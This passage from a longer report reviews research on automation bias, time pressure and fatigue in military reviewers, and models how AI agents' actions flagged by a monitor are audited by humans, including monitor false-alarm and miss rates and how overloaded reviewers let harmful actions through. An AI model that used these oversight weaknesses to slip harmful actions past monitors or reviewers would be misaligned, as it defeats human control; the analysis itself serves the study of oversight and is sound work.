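The rates in the second row are low partly because they include trials in which the AI was right, when nobody could have followed wrong advice. The modelled rates are more useful because they cover only trials with wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. By both measures, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

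The researchers suggest that West Point's training in high-stakes decisions and AI helped the cadets do this, though they accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, and people who are good at a task have less reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill. The two groups also differed in nationality and when they took the survey. The public answered in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot. The researchers argue that the timing matters little because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, but three years of using AI could still have changed how people respond to its advice.

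If education about AI were the main reason for the gap, participants who knew more about AI should have made fewer errors. The model showed no clear link between the two. It might have missed a link that rises and then falls, as in the nine-country study, but the result still makes it less likely that a short course on how AI works would turn the average recruit into a careful reviewer. General military training, or the kind of person West Point admits, could explain the gap just as well.

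The cadets' attitudes look like those of people with calibrated trust. Compared with the public, more of them saw many beneficial uses for AI, but they were also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than humans. They switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the team member as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to the young people in the comparison group.

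Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin count this as a sign of good calibration, and it was sensible given what the cadets had been told. But the advice was wrong at random whichever description came with it, so the cadets were trusting a label that carried no information about accuracy in this experiment. An officer at war would also depend on such labels, which may come from a contractor or a testing office. The Patriot crews of 2003 likewise had good reason to trust their system if they believed the Army's claims about its performance in 1991.

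### How often people reject good advice

The last row of the table probably doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that algorithm aversion was the much more common problem, even though both groups seem to have rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice.

The AI was right in about half of the trials, so it was right in roughly 258 of the cadets' 516. To reject correct advice 229 times in the ordinary sense, cadets would first have had to misidentify the aircraft in nearly nine out of ten of those trials, yet they had got 77% of the practice rounds right. The most likely explanation is that the study defines following advice as switching to it. A cadet who had already given the right answer and then learned that the AI agreed had no reason to switch, and may have been counted as rejecting the advice.

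The paper describes an analysis of cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, which would avoid this problem. But the 516 trials in the analysis look like nearly all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI and the cadet agreed. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there would be about 524 such rounds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. If it also counts agreement as rejection, the near-equal rates are very weak evidence about aversion in either group.

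There is better evidence that people turn against machines after seeing them fail. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that trust drops quickly after failures and recovers slowly. The Air Force's decision to take away Patriot's authority to fire after the shootdowns looks like a similar loss of trust, although an institution made it and it may have been justified.

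People can also adjust their trust sensibly when they learn how well the machine is doing. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes experiments in which people use an automated aid to sort production-line items into faulty and sound, and learn the true answer after each decision. Studies of this kind show that people are more willing to trust a more accurate machine.

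Reviewers in war seldom get such prompt feedback. An analyst in Gaza who approved a wrong name might never have found out, and in Minab the error was discovered only after the school had been hit. An aid's long record of good performance can also mislead people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore be least alert with the best systems, even though catching those systems' rare errors is the main reason to have a reviewer.

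### Random advice on whom to kill

The least encouraging experiments for the view that trained people review well are in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played a drone operator and were reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, and then a robot gave its opinion. They could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

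The robot introduced itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. Its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% of the time in the second (423 participants). Their initial answers were right 72.1% of the time in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%, the latter below the 50% expected from guessing.

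The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed their answers about 68% of the time with a talking humanoid and 65% with a plain machine that displayed its assessment in a text box. Replacing the robot with plain software would probably not have solved the problem.

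The cadets' 3.9% is much lower than these reversal rates, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Holbrook and colleagues counted reversals only when the robot disagreed with the participant. The cadet study's figure also includes trials in which the AI was right, or in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI. If participants identified aircraft as well in the easy rounds as in practice, cadets gave up a right answer about 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public did so about a third of the time. This rough estimate puts the public considerably closer to the drone participants and makes the cadets look more unusual.

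The evidence available to participants may explain part of the remaining gap. In the easy aircraft rounds, people could compare the wings and tail with a guide, but in the drone task they had to rely on their memory of a symbol they had seen for less than a second. Their average confidence in their first answer in the drone task was about 55 out of 100. Those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident than those who changed it, and in the second experiment participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They were wrong about the robot, but it is not foolish to defer to a partner that seems more capable when you are unsure.

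Participants seemed to take the killing seriously. They were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. But the experiments used untrained people, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task bears no resemblance to real military procedures. They recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police and medical staff. Until someone does, the results are best read as a warning about reviewers who lack good evidence of their own. They don't refute the finding that cadets did better when they had evidence.

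### From identifying aircraft to auditing an agent

The cadets identified each aircraft before they saw any advice. An auditor usually sees the machine's proposal first and may never form a separate opinion. The officer in the depot case, for example, reads in the agent's summary that the network traffic looks like an intrusion, then decides whether to disagree. The cadets' results may therefore overstate how well auditors would do. Having the officer judge the traffic before reading the summary would make the task more like the cadets', but it wouldn't guarantee an independent decision, since the drone participants also judged first and still deferred to the advice most of the time.

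A reviewer's first judgement may not stay independent of the AI for long. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people classified images with the help of a biased AI. They accepted its advice even when it was noticeably wrong, and in one experiment they kept making the same errors after the AI was gone. The bias also spread to ambiguous images. An officer who has spent months with an agent that treats heavy traffic as hostile might start to see intrusions where the agent does, and would then sincerely agree with it.

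An escalated audit also differs because the reviewer sees output from two machines, the agent and the monitor, and someone who trusts machines in general could follow either. None of these experiments showed people conflicting output from two systems, so they can't show which one an officer would tend to believe.

The cadet study tested only commission errors. When participants got no recommendation, they had no chance to change their answer, so the study could not show whether people overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka's students made many of these omission errors, and there is no evidence yet on whether cadets would make fewer.

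Cadets are also not serving officers, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest further experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers who are mid-career or later. They call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They cite earlier surveys by Paul Lushenko and a colleague, in which some military groups trusted AI in theory but were conservative about how it should be used and overseen. The pilots in the engine-fire test also held sound views about what to check, but they still shut down the engine.

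The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to finish the survey. They had only seconds for each aircraft, but they had not been awake all night, no commander was waiting for the answer, and a wrong answer had no consequences. An officer with the same training may check far less when reviewing an agent's actions near the end of a long shift.

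## How haste and fatigue affect checking

The four views of human review differ on whether rushed or tired reviewers could check properly if they tried. Critics of the Gaza target lists think no one could at that pace. Hawley came to doubt that people can reliably supervise systems like Patriot at all. If bad data was to blame for Minab, as others argue, reviewers would still need time to look beyond the record. Others put their hopes in training, but its effects would have to last through a rush and a night without sleep.

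Psychologists have studied haste and fatigue for decades, but mostly separately. Haste reduces checking, but it doesn't always produce more errors. More surprisingly, in some experiments tired people checked an automated aid at least as carefully as rested people did.

### The hours a review takes

Suppose a headquarters has to review 1,000 targets in a day. The number of people it needs depends on how long each review lasts.

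| Time per target | Total review time | Reviewers on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 14 |
| Two hours | 2,000 hours | 167 |

One Israeli officer described a pace of twenty seconds per review in Gaza. In ten minutes, a reviewer might be able to read a file and open one or two supporting reports. In two hours, the reviewer might also compare old and new satellite images, search the web and call another agency.

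A staff of 167 is large but not unreasonable. Dwoskin reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the Israeli army's target centre early in the war. If each worked a 12-hour shift, they put in 3,600 hours a day, or more than eight hours for each of the roughly 430 targets the army attacked daily. They also had to find the targets and write up the files, and they presumably examined many people and buildings that the army never attacked, so they had far less than eight hours for each review. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with 20-second reviews unless somebody decided that checking deserved very little of the total time.

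Real target lists are partly prepared in advance, as the American list for the first day in Iran probably was, which spreads the work over months or years. If staff had already vetted 800 of the 1,000 targets and needed ten minutes to recheck each one, while the 200 new ones took two hours each, the day's work would fall from 2,000 hours to 533. About 45 people could do it. But the saving is real only if the recheck can reveal that an old file, like the one on Minab, is out of date.

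### Why queues make reviews shallower

These totals assume that all the work is available at the start of the day. In an escalated audit, cases arrive when the monitor flags them, so reviewers can't use earlier idle time to check them.

The simplest queueing model has one reviewer, cases that arrive at random, and audits that vary in length around an average. The mean time from a case's arrival to the decision is 1/(service rate − arrival rate), where the service rate is the number of cases the reviewer could finish in an hour of steady work. If audits average 10 minutes, the service rate is six an hour. If three cases arrive per hour, the mean time is 1/(6 − 3) hours, or 20 minutes, half of it spent waiting. If arrivals rise by 80%, to 5.4 per hour, the mean time becomes five times as long, at 1/(6 − 5.4) hours, or 100 minutes, and an average of nine cases are waiting or under review.

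This happens because the reviewer's spare capacity has shrunk from 3 cases an hour to 0.6, so the backlog from one busy spell has barely cleared when the next begins. At six or more arrivals an hour, the queue grows without limit. The model probably understates the backlog in a real war, where cases come in bursts. An attack on a network might set off dozens of alerts in the same minute.

The officer in charge of such a queue can accept the delay or shorten the audits. To get back to a 20-minute average with 5.4 arrivals an hour, the reviewer has to finish cases at a rate of 8.4 an hour, which leaves about seven minutes for each. If arrivals then double, each audit has to take less than four and a half minutes. Even without orders to shorten the audits, a conscientious reviewer who can see nine cases on the screen, some of them urgent, may well start to skim.

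If two reviewers share the queue, with the same 5.4 arrivals an hour and 10-minute audits, the mean time drops from 100 minutes to about 13. But each reviewer would be idle for more than half of the shift, which a commander short of staff may find difficult to defend.

The same problem is harder to see when the reviewer has only a veto. Suppose an action goes ahead unless someone stops it within 30 minutes. If 5.4 cases arrive an hour, a reviewer who works through all of them in order would finish about three in four after the deadline. Skipping the expired cases would shorten the queue, but nobody would have reviewed them.

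### Supervising missiles

Some of the military research on how well people think when they have to hurry comes from Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes a simulation in which people supervised several Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators only made high-level decisions. The operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, and were also less aware of the situation. Their performance dropped whether new targets came up every four minutes or every two.

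The limit seems to come partly from how many things a person has to keep in mind, and a slower tempo does not entirely remove it. Cummings and her co-authors note that studies of air traffic control found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. The number would differ for other tasks, and 16 network alerts might be much easier or harder to follow than 16 missiles.

In automatic mode, Patriot crews had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire, which was too little time to rule out a false target or to ask anyone else whether an aircraft was friendly.

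Time pressure does not always change how people think. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues (2009) had people match missiles to missions with the help of planning software, then increased the time pressure towards the end. Participants used the software significantly more often when time was short, but their problem-solving strategies showed no statistically significant change. They may simply have used the software for the tedious parts of the same plan. How often people use a machine is therefore a poor measure of whether they have stopped checking it.

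### Time pressure and wrong advice

Experiments that measure whether people follow automated aids give conflicting results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to look for targets in a drone simulation with an automated aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. People under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable.

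The evidence on whether haste increases or reduces reliance on automation is less sharply divided than *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) suggests. The paper cites work by Rice as evidence of an increase, and work by Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey, psychologists in Berlin, as evidence of a reduction. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), people searched for target letters in a simulated medical image. They had to move a mouse to see each part of it, so the researchers could measure how much they inspected. Participants searched less when time was short and also when they had an aid, and the researchers took this as a sign that they were following the aid without checking it thoroughly.

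Yet these participants did not always follow the aid. A person and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone, with or without time pressure, so when people overruled it they must have been wrong more often than right. They relied on the aid so much that they didn't search properly, but they still overruled it too often to benefit fully from its accuracy. A single "reliance" score can go up or down depending on which of these behaviors it measures.

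The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is more useful for audits because it tested experts and looked separately at cases where bad advice overturned good judgements. Twenty-eight pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.

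The AI helped overall, and it helped most when time was short. But in 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, a specialist who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing its wrong prediction. Nineteen of these switches happened with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not change how often they happened. It may have made the errors larger, since the specialists' estimates in these cases missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it.

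With only 19 cases on each side, that difference could easily be chance. The specialists' weighting of the AI's advice across all the images is better evidence. Rosbach and colleagues scored this weighting from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). A specialist who first estimated 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a modest but statistically significant shift. Like the 3.9% for the West Point cadets, the 7% figure understates the danger of wrong advice, because it includes the assessments in which the AI was right.

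Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists usually hurry because they have many cases, not because each case has a time limit. The same is true of reviewers with a queue. A time limit only restricts how long a reviewer can look at one case, but a reviewer with nine cases on the screen also has to decide which ones to spend time on.

### When haste leads people to accept

Much of the conflict between the experiments' findings makes sense if haste pushes people towards whatever takes the least work. When the aid gives a quick verdict and checking it means opening several files, people short of time will probably accept more verdicts. In the depot case, an officer in a hurry will read the summary and skip the call. When the aid's output takes a while to read or interpret, people may ignore it and trust their first impression. This is an inference, since few of the experiments directly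 varied how much work checking took, but it suggests that the layout of an audit matters as much as the time limit.

Simpler displays may not solve this. Cummings and her co-authors tested two missile-planning displays with military personnel. Users said the detailed display created too much work, but that the simpler graphical one did not show enough for them to fully understand the problem. A reviewer who sees only the simpler display can approve quickly without having much to check.

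Luggage screening shows another reason why haste favours approval. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either five or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray image, again by uncovering it piece by piece. Those with five seconds were worse at detecting threats, and they inspected less of the image when it contained no weapon. A screener can stop on finding a knife, but has to look through the whole bag to be sure it is safe. Likewise, an auditor needs only one good reason to refuse a proposal, but has to look everywhere a reason might be before approving it responsibly. A shorter audit therefore mostly cuts into the search for reasons to refuse.

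The difficulty of the task seems to matter as well. In *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, time pressure helped people with a reliable aid perform better only when the targets were hard to find. People with plenty of time tended to ignore the aid and do worse than it would have done alone. People who had to rush complied with the aid and did about as well as it or better.

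Rice and colleagues suggest using haste to counter algorithm aversion, and results like these can seem to support that, but total accuracy is the wrong measure for an audit. Suppose that 95 of 100 proposals are sound. An unhurried reviewer who catches four of the five bad ones but wrongly blocks eight sound ones is right 91 times. A hurried reviewer who approves everything is right 95 times but catches none of the bad ones. The army should want the first reviewer if a wrong block causes a delay of a few minutes and a wrong approval kills people, but the choice is less obvious if each wrong block leaves a unit without shells.

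The outcome also depends on what happens when time runs out. In the luggage experiment, failing to respond counted as judging the bag safe. An escalated audit could instead count a missing response as a refusal. Haste would then block more actions, and commanders would soon complain about the delays.

### Long watches

Cummings and her co-authors describe performance as best at moderate workloads and poor at both extremes. Reviewers can therefore fail because too little is happening as well as too much, as Major General Vane suspected of the Patriot crews.

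In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force worried that radar operators hunting submarines were missing faint echoes, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth designed a now-classic experiment to study the problem. People watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small, regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as the two-hour session went on, and much of the decline in detection came in the first half-hour. Hawley's half-hour limit for watching a quiet display fits this result.

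Psychologists call the decline in detections during sustained watching a vigilance decrement. Later reviews described such watching as taxing work, because a person has to keep paying attention while getting almost nothing in return. Detections can also fall because people become less willing to report doubtful signals that they still see.

People can become less accurate over time even with automated help, and they may also rely on that help less. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber, 2019) reports an experiment in which 131 people monitored several simulated drones for two hours, with automated help and a deliberately light workload. Their accuracy on the harder of two surveillance tasks fell over time, especially when the automation was unreliable. They also depended on the automation less, whereas their dependence should have risen if tired people simply let the machine decide. They seem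 to have disengaged from both the task and the aid.

*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) suggests that fatigue makes people worse at catching what automation misses. In the study, 204 students ran a simulated air traffic sector. Software resolved or highlighted most of the 30 pairs of aircraft on course to come too close, but the students had to notice the six it missed. Every three minutes they rated their fatigue, workload and trust out of 10. Students caught fewer of the missed conflicts when they felt more tired or busier. With each extra point, they were roughly 1.4 to 1.75 times less likely to catch one.

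The researchers did not control how tired the students were, so students who were struggling for some other reason may have reported more fatigue. Students who trusted the software more than usual caught more of its misses. This goes against the view that trust stops people from checking, although an earlier experiment by the same group found that rising trust slowed people down.

The reviewer in an escalated audit has an advantage over Mackworth's subjects, who had to watch a clock face for signals, because the monitor picks out the suspicious cases. The vigilance research applies more directly to the actions the monitor lets through. If the same officer must also watch those, detection will probably become poor within the first hour.

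### Soldiers without sleep

Tiredness from a long watch usually passes with a break, but soldiers often start the watch short of sleep. According to the U.S. Army Medical Research and Development Command's *DOD Highlights Research to Tackle Warfighter Fatigue*, an article on a 2024 conference, about two-thirds of American service members do not get enough sleep, twice the civilian average. It also cites an Army study in which the combat effectiveness of soldiers who slept four hours a night dropped by up to 85%. That figure is an upper limit for a broad measure of fighting ability, so it does not show how many bad proposals a tired reviewer would miss.

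Extreme sleep loss damages quick judgement. *Soldiers "Drunk" with Fatigue* (2003) describes a US Army study of special forces during combat exercises. Navy SEALs slept for one hour out of 73, and their average number of errors on one test of quick decisions rose from one or two to more than 15. They were also under severe physical stress, so the increase cannot be attributed to sleep loss alone.

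A study of West Point cadets tested a milder, better-controlled amount of sleep loss. The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep deprivation negatively affects split second decision making study shows* (2009) describes 49 cadets who sorted items into categories twice, 24 hours apart. Between sessions, 28 slept and 21 stayed awake. The task relied on information integration, in which people combine several features at once without being able to state a rule. The researchers compare it to deciding in a split second whether somebody is an enemy, a civilian or a comrade. Staying awake impaired information integration in the short term.

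Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports an experiment in which sleep loss also hindered decisions that depend on adapting to feedback. For a reviewer, this might matter most when a reliable agent starts making mistakes. A tired officer may keep treating odd proposals as routine when a rested one might have noticed after two or three that something had changed. The experiment did not test that situation.

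In 2001, the psychologist Rolf Larsen published an experiment on refusing orders, involving 44 Norwegian military cadets who had barely slept for several days during a combat exercise. They were ordered to fire at what they expected to be dummies, but living people had taken the dummies' places. Fifty-nine per cent of the cadets fired their weapons, which the researchers had secretly made harmless.

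Some of those who fired may not have noticed the people, and others may have noticed and obeyed anyway. In an audit, failing to notice a problem and failing to refuse an order need different remedies. The figure also does not show how many rested cadets would have followed the same order. Most sleep research measures speed and accuracy, but an audit also depends on whether a tired person will say no to a superior.

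### Tired people with an automated aid

Manzey's group in Berlin found that people checked an automated aid somewhat more carefully when they were short of sleep. Engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system and diagnosed its faults with the aid's help, once during the day and once at night after more than 20 hours awake. At night they spent longer verifying the aid's diagnoses, 22.7 seconds instead of 19.6, and looked at slightly more of the relevant readings. Near the end of the second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis for the first time. Seven of the 16 students working by day followed it, compared with one of the 16 working at night.

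Clegg, Wickens and colleagues, in *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, used the same simulation to test the effect of time of day without keeping anyone up all night. Some participants worked at 5 a.m. and others at 5 p.m. The early group checked the system's oxygen and nitrogen levels more often, and took more steps to confirm the diagnosis the first time the aid gave wrong advice. Even so, most attempted repairs on that fault were wrong in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups.

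People who know they are tired may take more care to compensate, but this leaves less effort for other tasks. In Berlin, students working at night responded more slowly to a secondary task. In another multitasking test, Clegg and colleagues found that detection of a red warning light fell from 85% in the afternoon to 64% in the early morning. The drop appeared only when the main tracking task was difficult. Clegg and colleagues also cite a review that found that sleep loss harms simple monitoring more than complex work, and that its effects are about three times as large at night. A tired officer might therefore examine the flagged proposal carefully but miss a warning elsewhere on the screen.

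Experiments on paid students are an imperfect guide to a military campaign, because the students know they are being watched and lose only one night of sleep. Evidence from service members is harder to find. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of active-duty personnel trained to find threats on the sea floor. The personnel searched sonar images while software circled possible targets, and had to accept or reject each circle. Some of the circles were wrong, as happens in the field. The analysis covered 36 people who stayed awake for about 24 hours without caffeine.

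| | Rested (7 a.m. or 6 p.m.) | After midnight | 7 a.m. next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real targets found | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| False cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Average time to finish | 103 minutes | 84 minutes | 73 minutes |

Fatigue did not make participants more likely to accept the software's mistakes. They accepted slightly fewer when tired, though the evidence for a difference was weak. They also worked faster, perhaps because they had become familiar with the task or wanted to go to bed. Practice may have masked some of the harm from fatigue. Smith and colleagues did not test tired participants without the software, so they could not show that the software kept performance steady.

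By the last session, participants' confidence was a less accurate guide to whether they were right, and they had become more confident in their false alarms. They also trusted the software less, even though it was as accurate as before. In the real job, a commander uses these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a possible mine. An audit that asks tired reviewers to refer only the cases they feel unsure about could fail because their confidence has become less reliable, even if their decisions are on average as good as before.

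### Haste and fatigue together

None of these experiments combined sleep loss, time pressure and an AI's advice. Smith and colleagues came closest, but they let people work at their own pace, with up to three hours for each session. The pathologists worked against a countdown but were not sleep-deprived. We can only infer how a reviewer behaves under both sleep loss and time pressure.

Haste and fatigue together may be worse than either alone. The Berlin students seem to have protected themselves from the aid's mistake by checking more, and they spent about 16% longer on each diagnosis at night. If a tired reviewer did the same with 10-minute audits, each would take about 11.6 minutes, and the reviewer would finish just under 5.2 cases an hour instead of six. With 5.4 cases arriving every hour, the backlog would grow throughout the shift. The reviewer could keep up only by giving up the extra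 care, working faster than a rested person or leaving some cases for somebody else.

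## Whether flagged cases get real scrutiny

A tired reviewer with a long queue might still look closely at a case that arrives with a warning. Patriot crews and Israeli analysts had no such warning; the machine's output gave them a reason to attack, so anyone who trusted it would approve the attack. In an escalated audit, the monitor has marked the action as suspicious, which is a reason to refuse it.

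Flagging could help reviewers by filtering out most of the harmless actions, which leaves more time for each one that remains, and by alerting them that something may be wrong. Because the agent and the monitor disagree, a reviewer can't settle the case just by trusting automation. A reviewer who defers to the monitor may even become too strict.

Flagged cases may not get real scrutiny, because when harmful actions are very rare, even a good monitor mostly flags harmless ones. Reviewers discover this after a few shifts and may start to treat a flag as routine paperwork. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. It can happen without haste or fatigue, though either would probably make it worse.

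### A day with 10,000 actions

Suppose AI agents on an army's networks take 10,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 2% of the rest, so reviewers receive nine harmful actions and about 200 harmless ones, or about 209 flags. Spending 10 minutes on each would take about 35 hours a day, which three people could cover in 12-hour shifts. Without the monitor, reviewing all 10,000 actions would take 139 people.

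A false alarm rate of 2% sounds low, but it applies to 9,990 harmless actions, so only about one flag in 23 is real.

If 90% of harmful actions are flagged for review and reviewers stop 95% of those, the whole process stops 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). If haste cuts the reviewers' rate to 50%, it stops only 45%. With five harmful actions, the chance that at least one gets through is about 54% when the process stops 85.5% of them (1 − 0.855⁵) and about 98% when it stops 45%.

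A reviewer who refused every flagged action without reading it would stop 90% of the harmful ones, which is more than the careful reviewer stops. But that reviewer would also block about 200 sound actions a day, and on a network under attack some of those would be necessary defences. The careful reviewer contributes mainly by letting the sound actions through. Staying alert in this job is hard because the right answer is yes about 96% of the time.

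Tuning a monitor to raise fewer false alarms usually makes it miss more real problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an automatic checker the company built for its coding agent, Claude Code. The checker's fast first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. When a slower second stage re-examined those flags, the false alarms fell to 0.4%, but the misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they come from only 52 real actions. The table shows what monitors with these error rates would do with the same 10,000 actions.

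| Monitor | Harmless actions flagged | Harmful actions flagged | Review time | Harmful actions stopped if reviewers stop 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 200 | 9 | 35 hours | 85.5% |
| Fast stage only | 849 | 9.3 | 143 hours | 88.7% |
| Both stages | 40 | 8.3 | 8 hours | 78.9% |

The fast stage looks best in the last column, but only about one in 92 of its flags is real. If so many false alarms led reviewers to stop fewer than about 84% of the harmful actions they saw, the system would do worse than the two-stage version with careful reviewers.

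### Mistakes that the monitor and the reviewer share

The 85.5% figure assumes that reviewers stop 95% of the harmful actions the monitor flags, but they may have scored 95% on easier cases or with better evidence. Suppose six of the nine flagged harmful actions are plainly wrong and the other three look almost normal in the network logs, so the monitor barely flagged them. An officer who reads the same logs will also find those three almost normal. If the officer stops 95% of the six obvious actions but only one of the other three, the system stops 67% of all harmful actions.

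When the monitor fails to flag an action, the action goes through without reaching the reviewing officer, so a blind spot they share does no extra damage. It does damage if commanders also expect the officer to skim the unflagged actions for ones the monitor missed, but provide only the same out-of-date inventory that caused the monitor to miss them.

The 54% figure also assumes that the system catches or misses each harmful action independently. If one bad inventory entry lies behind all five actions, the monitor and the reviewer may well pass all of them or none. In the extreme case, where errors are fully shared, the chance that at least one action gets through falls to 14.5%, but the chance that all five get through rises from about one in 16,000 to the same 14.5%.

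Experiments in which people search a display for a target give mixed evidence on whether a second look repeats the first look's mistakes. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. When the displays mixed two kinds of target, people missed the same kind both times almost twice as often as chance predicted (12.8% against 6.8%). But *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) cites an experiment with simple letters in which missing a target once barely changed the chance of missing it again. A second look probably helps much more when the first failed through a lapse of attention than when the target is hard to recognise.

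### Missing what is rare

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed that people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches of baggage X-rays and medical images. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that it affects trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and that it has been hard to reduce.

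*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a test of experts by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. The experts missed 30% of the cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The images were equally hard both times, so the difference probably came from what the experts expected to find.

This is good news for flagging, because harmful actions are less rare among the actions a monitor flags. In the worked example, they make up 0.1% of all actions but 4.3% of the flagged ones. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, a study by Mitroff and Biggs of millions of searches, suggests how much that could matter. The searchers were players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted an item 92%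 of the time if its kind appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of the time if its kind appeared in less than 0.15%.

However, the players seemed to respond to how often each kind of item appeared. Harmful actions come in many kinds, such as deleting a backup or cutting off a depot. If the nine harmful actions in the example were spread evenly over 30 kinds, each kind would make up about 0.14% of the flags. A reviewer might become good at catching the two or three kinds that come up every week and still miss one that comes up twice a year.

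The effect may be weaker in an audit, because people usually finish a visual search in seconds, whereas a 10-minute audit gives the reviewer time to reason and ask questions. But an officer who expects to find nothing may decide after two minutes that there is nothing to find, especially under combat tempo.

### Drug alerts

Hospitals have years of experience with mostly false warnings. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that could interact, the software interrupts with an alert, which the doctor can override. The review *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission. The centre later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant and withdrew the system for a redesign.

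An override rate of about 90% could reflect good judgment, since a perfect doctor would override 92% of alerts if 92% were insignificant. The worry is that doctors also override the important ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* argues that false alerts make overriding a habit, so clinicians overlook warnings that could prevent harm. There is some evidence that the number of alerts matters. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. But these were self-reports, and busy wards may both produce more alerts and leave nurses less time to read them.

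*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* notes that researchers also blame low relevance and poor visual design for overrides. This suggests that people will respond to an alert if it seems worth the interruption. For example, *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrower set of alerts, which warned about common painkillers only when a patient's genes made them riskier. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. Emergency departments accepted 96%, while family and internal medicine accepted 48%. Emergency staff are among the more hurried people in a hospital, so pace alone doesn't determine how people respond.

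The label on an alert seems to matter as well. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that one hospital's system intercepted prescriptions after 97% of mandatory alerts, 54% of warnings and 1% of reminders. Mandatory alerts may simply be harder to click past, so these figures may reflect the software as much as staff attention. The reminders are still a useful caution, since more than 52,000 of them led to only 517 interceptions.

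### Air traffic alerts

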